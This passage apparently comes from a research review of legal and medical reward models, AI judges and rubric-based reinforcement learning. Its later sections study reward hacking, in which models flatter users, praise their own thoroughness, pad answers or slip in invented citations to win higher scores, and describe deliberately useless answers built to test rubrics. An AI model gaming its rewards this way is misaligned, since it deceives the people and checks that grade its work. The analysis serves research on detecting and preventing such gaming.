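To make the pairs, legal annotators wrote a rubric for each task, based on a reference answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored answers from about 30 models against these rubrics, except on three types of task where a formula set the score. When the task was to predict a prison sentence, for example, an answer lost one point out of 100 for each month of error. The researchers paired answers with clearly different scores and kept a pair only if a master's student in law agreed with the scores about which answer was better.

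The tested models had to pick the better answer without seeing the rubric or the reference answer. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 86.9% correct. The best purpose-built reward models got about 78%, and most of the others were near 70%. Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general models are currently the most robust choice for judging legal answers.

Size probably explains most of that lead. None of the reward models has more than 8 billion parameters, and the leading general models are far larger. The table compares six of the reward models with the general models they seem, from their names, to be built on.

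| Starting model | Prompted as a judge | Trained as a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 78.1%, 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4% | 67.0%, 68.9%, 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8% | 68.2% |

Reward model training usually raises scores by 1 to 4 points over a general model of the same size. Using a larger general model helps more, with the largest Qwen3 model scoring 81.5%.

Legal training helped even less. LegalOne-8B, a model specialized in law, scored 74.7%, slightly below the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. It did better than Qwen3-8B on pairs that test legal knowledge (83.5% compared with 76.5%) but worse on legal writing (54.8% compared with 70.6%), where it was hardly better than guessing.

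All these accuracies partly measure agreement with Gemini, which scored the answers in 86% of the pairs. Gemini 3 Flash ranked fourth, so the labels don't obviously favor Gemini models. In a blind check on a small sample, two people agreed 79% of the time, or 84% excluding ties. Claude's higher score of 86.9% doesn't show that it judges legal answers better than a lawyer, because the researchers had already removed pairs on which the student and the automatic score disagreed.

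The benchmark also gives more evidence on whether a judge can write its own rubric. When five judges drafted a rubric for each question before choosing, accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points for four of them and fell by 9 points for Kimi K2.5. Huang and colleagues suspect that the drafts covered only broad qualities such as clarity and missed the legal issues. Accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points when the judges saw the reference answer instead of drafting a rubric. Some of that gain is circular, because the annotators had written their rubrics from the same reference answers. Real clients' questions also don't come with reference answers.

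Huang and colleagues then trained legal reward models on 39,000 pairs labeled with GPT-5.2's scores. Qwen3-8B got 73.0% when trained to output a single number, which is worse than the untrained model, and 79.0% when trained to write out its verdict. The older Qwen2.5-7B gained more, rising from 65.8% to 72.6% with the single-number design. So legal training can help a weak judge but may add little to a good general one.

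*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) presents the earlier, narrower benchmark. Its 100 questions cover criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, and each comes with ten retrieved passages. Sometimes the passage with the answer is missing, and the better response says that the evidence is insufficient. Experts wrote the questions and reference answers, but an AI judge labelled the responses, and no lawyer checked the 1,220 response pairs.

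Ministral-8B, a small open model, preferred the right response 59.3% of the time. Training on the legal pairs raised this only to 61.9%, apparently because the responses differed in length. A refusal is usually much shorter than an answer, so a model can learn to favor a certain length instead of checking the evidence. After Franzone and colleagues rewrote responses to similar lengths and added general training pairs, accuracy reached 84.9%.

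Questions with an answer key are a better test of whether the training helped, because no AI judge set the standard. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about US housing law rose from 54% to 70%. Before training, the model answered "yes" to nearly all of them. Accuracy on US bar exam questions rose only 4 points, from 56% to 61% after rounding, which could easily be chance. The ability to check an answer against a supplied statute seems to carry over to another country's law more easily than legal reasoning does.

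### Preference tests in medicine and science

*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on 1,026 questions about medical images. Three general practitioners picked the better of two AI answers to each question. OpenAI's o1 agreed with them 68.9% of the time, more than any other model. Five models with medical training agreed 51% to 58% of the time, so some of them may have been choosing at random.

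These models are now old, and most of the medical ones are small, so their low scores are weak evidence about current judges. The human standard is also uncertain. Ding and colleagues report that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer they checked, but this is guaranteed when three doctors choose between two options. They also report that all three agreed in most cases, which is more informative. Still, the images included eye scans and tissue samples, which specialists would normally read.

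For general tasks, Malik and colleagues found that purpose-built reward models outperformed general judges. Models had to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best reward model, from the Skywork family and built on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, compared with 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it scored only 70.9% on the Chinese legal pairs. Another Skywork model, built on Qwen3-8B, did worse on the general test (78.4%) but better on the legal one (78.1%), so a developer choosing between the two by general score would have picked the weaker one for legal work. One likely reason for the difference is that Qwen models are stronger in Chinese.

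The mathematics part of the same test gives some evidence about science, because it includes physics and chemistry questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% on this part, compared with 77.6% for the best reward model. Unlike a reward model that only outputs a number, a general judge can work out the solution before it chooses. But these questions have definite answers, so the result may not apply to judging a research proposal.

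### Why preference accuracy is not enough

Accuracy on such tests is a good predictor of performance in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had a model write 16 answers to each question on seven standard tests, and had 113 reward models choose among them. A reward model's accuracy correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test in law with four answers per question, and ten judges and reward models ranked in almost the same order as on their benchmark. The gains were small, however. The best judge scored 54.3, compared with 51.0 for random choice, and one reward model did slightly worse than random.

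Reinforcement learning is less predictable. Malik and colleagues trained a model with 17 different reward models. Reward models with accuracies from 50% to 69% produced about equally good results if they shared a starting model and similar training questions with the model being trained. Some of the most accurate reward models had a different starting model, and training with them often brought no improvement. The researchers call accuracy a prerequisite for good training but "not sufficient".

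One reason is that accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while training also depends on the size of the gap between scores. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly but gives them nearly equal scores provides a weak training signal.

Training also selects for a reward model's rare mistakes. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, such as an impressive but invented citation, that makes the reward model score it far too high. A benchmark of 1,331 pairs would contain about three such answers, which could lower accuracy by only 0.2 points. A developer who picks the best of four answers would encounter the trick 0.4% of the time, but with 1,000 answers to choose from, this rises to 63%. Reinforcement learning goes further, because the trick becomes more common each time it scores well.

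### How criteria become a reward

A rubric can provide the score directly, without a reward model trained on preferences. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the best-known versions. A language model receives a question and a reference answer and writes a list of criteria. It gives each criterion a weight and labels it "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall" (a common mistake). Under the instructions, an answer that leaves out something essential, such as a safety check, is invalid.

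An AI judge then checks each answer against the criteria. The reward is usually the weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of how to stop models from gaming rubrics.

Suppose a rubric about chest pain has an essential criterion worth 5 points (tells the patient to call an ambulance), an important one worth 3 (asks when the pain began) and an optional one worth 1 (is brief). The model in training writes four answers. The first meets all three criteria and gets 9/9. The second doesn't ask when the pain began and gets 6/9, the third doesn't tell the patient to call an ambulance and gets 4/9, and the fourth meets only the criterion for brevity and gets 1/9.

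Gunjal and colleagues train with GRPO, a method that compares each answer's score with the average for its group. The average here is 5/9, so the four answers differ from it by +4/9, +1/9, −1/9 and −4/9. Training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. A criterion that all four answers meet, or that none of them meets, has no effect, so a medically sound rubric made up only of such criteria would teach the model nothing.

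An alternative to rubrics is to have the judge rate each answer directly on a scale. Gunjal and colleagues report that the best version of rubric training scored up to 31% higher than this method on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 0.30 to about 0.39. In an earlier version of the study, rubric rewards also matched or beat rewards based on comparison with an expert's reference answer. Rubrics helped smaller judges most, probably because checking one stated point is easier than weighing a whole answer.

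The HealthBench result is partly circular. HealthBench scores also come from rubrics, so a model that learns to cover likely checklist items in plain words will do well even if a physician would find its answers no better. GPQA-Diamond is scored against an answer key, without a judge or rubric, and the gain there was much smaller. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since training on long answers may do little for multiple-choice questions, but the GPQA figure is more reliable evidence that rubric training made the model better at science.

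### Reusable criteria for health questions

Having experts write a rubric for every training question is expensive. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse physicians' work. They used software to group similar HealthBench criteria for tasks that involve health data, then corrected the groups by hand, which left 29 general criteria. One is that a response should not invent clinical information that the user hasn't reported. For each question, a language model picks the relevant criteria, 11.5 on average. The reward is the number of good features minus the number of faults, divided by the number of criteria. It does not use the physicians' weights.

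The table shows how Qwen3-8B scored on conversations it hadn't trained on. GPT-4.1 graded the answers with the physicians' original rubrics.

| Criteria used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| One generic instruction to be helpful | 0.278 |
| Rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question | 0.321 |
| The 29 criteria, selected for each question | 0.345 |
| All 29 criteria for every question | 0.051 |

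In the last row, applying all of the physicians' criteria to every question was much worse than using a single generic instruction. One criterion, for example, requires the answer to provide a combination therapy, which is bad advice for a patient who needs one drug or none. A list of sound medical principles is evidently not much use without a way to select the ones that matter for each question.

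The gap between the selected criteria and GPT-4.1's rubrics is only 0.024. The test used only some of the 477 conversations in the full set of health data tasks, so the gap could be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues say that grading with physicians' rubrics avoids circularity, but it avoids only the worst kind, in which the reward is also the test. The 29 criteria are condensed from rubrics in the same benchmark, so the model still trained on a summary of what the test measures. The model's prompt also includes the selected criteria, which helps even without training. Adding them to GPT-5's prompt raised its score for awareness of context from 0.23 to 0.50, while completeness hardly changed (0.57 to 0.59). Repeating the grading with o3 gave nearly the same figures, but o3 used the same rubrics.

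CSEDB, a Chinese medical benchmark with its own experts and its own kind of rubric, is a better test. Training with the selected criteria also gave the best results there for both model sizes. The average answer shrank from 683 tokens before training to 364 after, so padding can't explain the gains. In one example, a user asked for a child's ear infection to be written up as a clinical note, and the trained model left out examination findings that the original model had made up.

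In *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a medical reward model to score several qualities separately, so that no general judge has to check criteria during training. The model they trained with it scored 62.7 on HealthBench, about 45% higher than the Qwen model they started from. Language models wrote the training rubrics and scored the practice answers, and an AI judge also used rubrics to produce the HealthBench score, so the result is weak evidence of what physicians would think of the answers.

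### Satisfying a rubric without giving better answers

Training on a rubric can go wrong in two ways, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The judge may give credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the answers get worse in ways that no criterion covers.

A stronger judge helps with the first problem. *Rubric Dropout* detects it by having both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family grade answers to unfamiliar questions at regular intervals during training. If the training judge's scores rise faster than the stronger judge's, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge's weaknesses. It might flatter the user, praise its own thoroughness or write at great length, all of which *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*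 (2026) lists as known tricks.

The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that rubric scores can conflict with judgments of overall quality. In the experiments on medical and scientific questions, strong AI judges using the rubric scored the trained model's answers higher than the untrained model's, but similar judges preferred the untrained model's answers when they compared the two without a rubric. The researchers attribute this to rubrics that rewarded completeness more directly than they penalized padding, irrelevance and factual errors. However, the comparison treats AI judgment without a rubric as the standard, and such judges often overlook omissions, so only experts could settle which verdict was right.

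In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write medical tasks and rubrics, trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B on them, and tested it on HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians. On writing tasks, such as referral letters and discharge summaries, the score rose only from 0.194 to 0.199, although the model had learned to satisfy its training rubrics. Dai and colleagues think those rubrics rewarded the standard form of a letter regardless of its content.

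In one training task, the question is whether blood thinners are worth the risk of bleeding for an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who keeps falling. The rubric missed two clinical errors. One was giving the patient one point instead of two for age on a stroke-risk scale, and the other was recommending a reduced dose without knowing the patient's weight or kidney function. The reward on this task fell from 0.94 to 0.48 once the rubric had criteria for both errors.

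### Training on repaired rubrics

Dai and colleagues tried to find such gaps before training. For each new task, a model reads the rubric and tries to write a useless answer that still meets as many of the criteria as it can. It also answers the task honestly, with the rubric hidden. If the honest answer doesn't score at least 0.20 higher than the useless one, the rubric needs repair. Nearly 99% of the model-written rubrics failed this test.

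The model repairs a rubric by proposing new criteria. A criterion that awards points stays only if the honest answer meets it and the useless one doesn't, and a criterion that deducts points stays only if the reverse is true. After up to two rounds, the useless answer's average lead fell from 0.43 to 0.01. Most repaired rubrics still failed the test, but the researchers trained on them anyway. The system also rewrites its instructions for creating tasks and rubrics, based on the tricks it has found.

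The table shows the results for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which trained only on medical tasks. Some figures are the starting scores plus the reported gains.

| Test | Before training | Unrepaired rubrics | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 0.374 | 0.392 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench Hard | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.246 |
| PRBench Hard, law and finance | 0.189 | 0.201 | 0.255 |
| ProfBench, science and business | 0.345 | 0.392 | 0.425 |

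Training on medicine improved answers in law, finance and science, and the full method improved them more than unrepaired rubrics did. Scores on the legal part of PRBench Hard rose by 5.6 points. The PRBench result is the strongest evidence of transfer because it is based on 550 tasks. ProfBench has 40 tasks, so the 3.3-point difference between the two kinds of training could be due to chance. The 13-point gain in chemistry could be too, since it comes from ten tasks.

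The repairs may account for only a small share of the improvement. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.424 on HealthBench Professional with unrepaired rubrics. It scored 0.506 when the system could revise its instructions but used no useless answers or repairs, and 0.533 when both were added. Three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from better instructions for writing tasks and rubrics. Dai and colleagues credit the improved reward with most of the transfer to PRBench, but the full method also changed the training tasks, and they don't report a version that separates the two effects.

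We would also expect this transfer if the model had partly learned how to write for a rubric. In all four tests, as in training, an AI judge checks answers against a weighted list. Experts wrote the test rubrics, which makes this less circular than Health-SCORE's main test, and a different judge, GPT-5.4, gave the same ordering on HealthBench Professional. But that judge and the main training judge both come from OpenAI, and no physicians or lawyers compared the answers. A model that learned to state every number and condition explicitly would score higher in any field, but a lawyer might find its answers longer without finding them more useful. HealthBench Professional deducts about 0.03 for every extra 1,000 characters, while PRBench and ProfBench have no length penalty.

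Dai and colleagues also collected 12,147 cases in which an AI judge, comparing answers without the rubric, preferred a lower-scoring answer to the one that scored highest on the rubric. In a third of the cases, the top-scoring answer said something wrong or unsafe that no criterion penalized. In 29%, a loosely worded criterion gave credit for a passing mention, and in 14% the rubric itself was wrong, outdated or too rigid. The faults varied by field, with unpenalized errors most common on the tasks modelled on PRBench (39%) and mistaken rubrics most common on those modelled on ProfBench (32%).

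Rubrics that left out something a good answer should contain made up at most 1% of the cases in any field, so Dai and colleagues advise developers to focus on penalizing errors. However, the method can't detect many such omissions because it compares two answers by the same model, and both may leave out the same warning. GPT-4o's rubrics, for instance, missed most of the physicians' criteria in the study by Chen, Maiga and colleagues.
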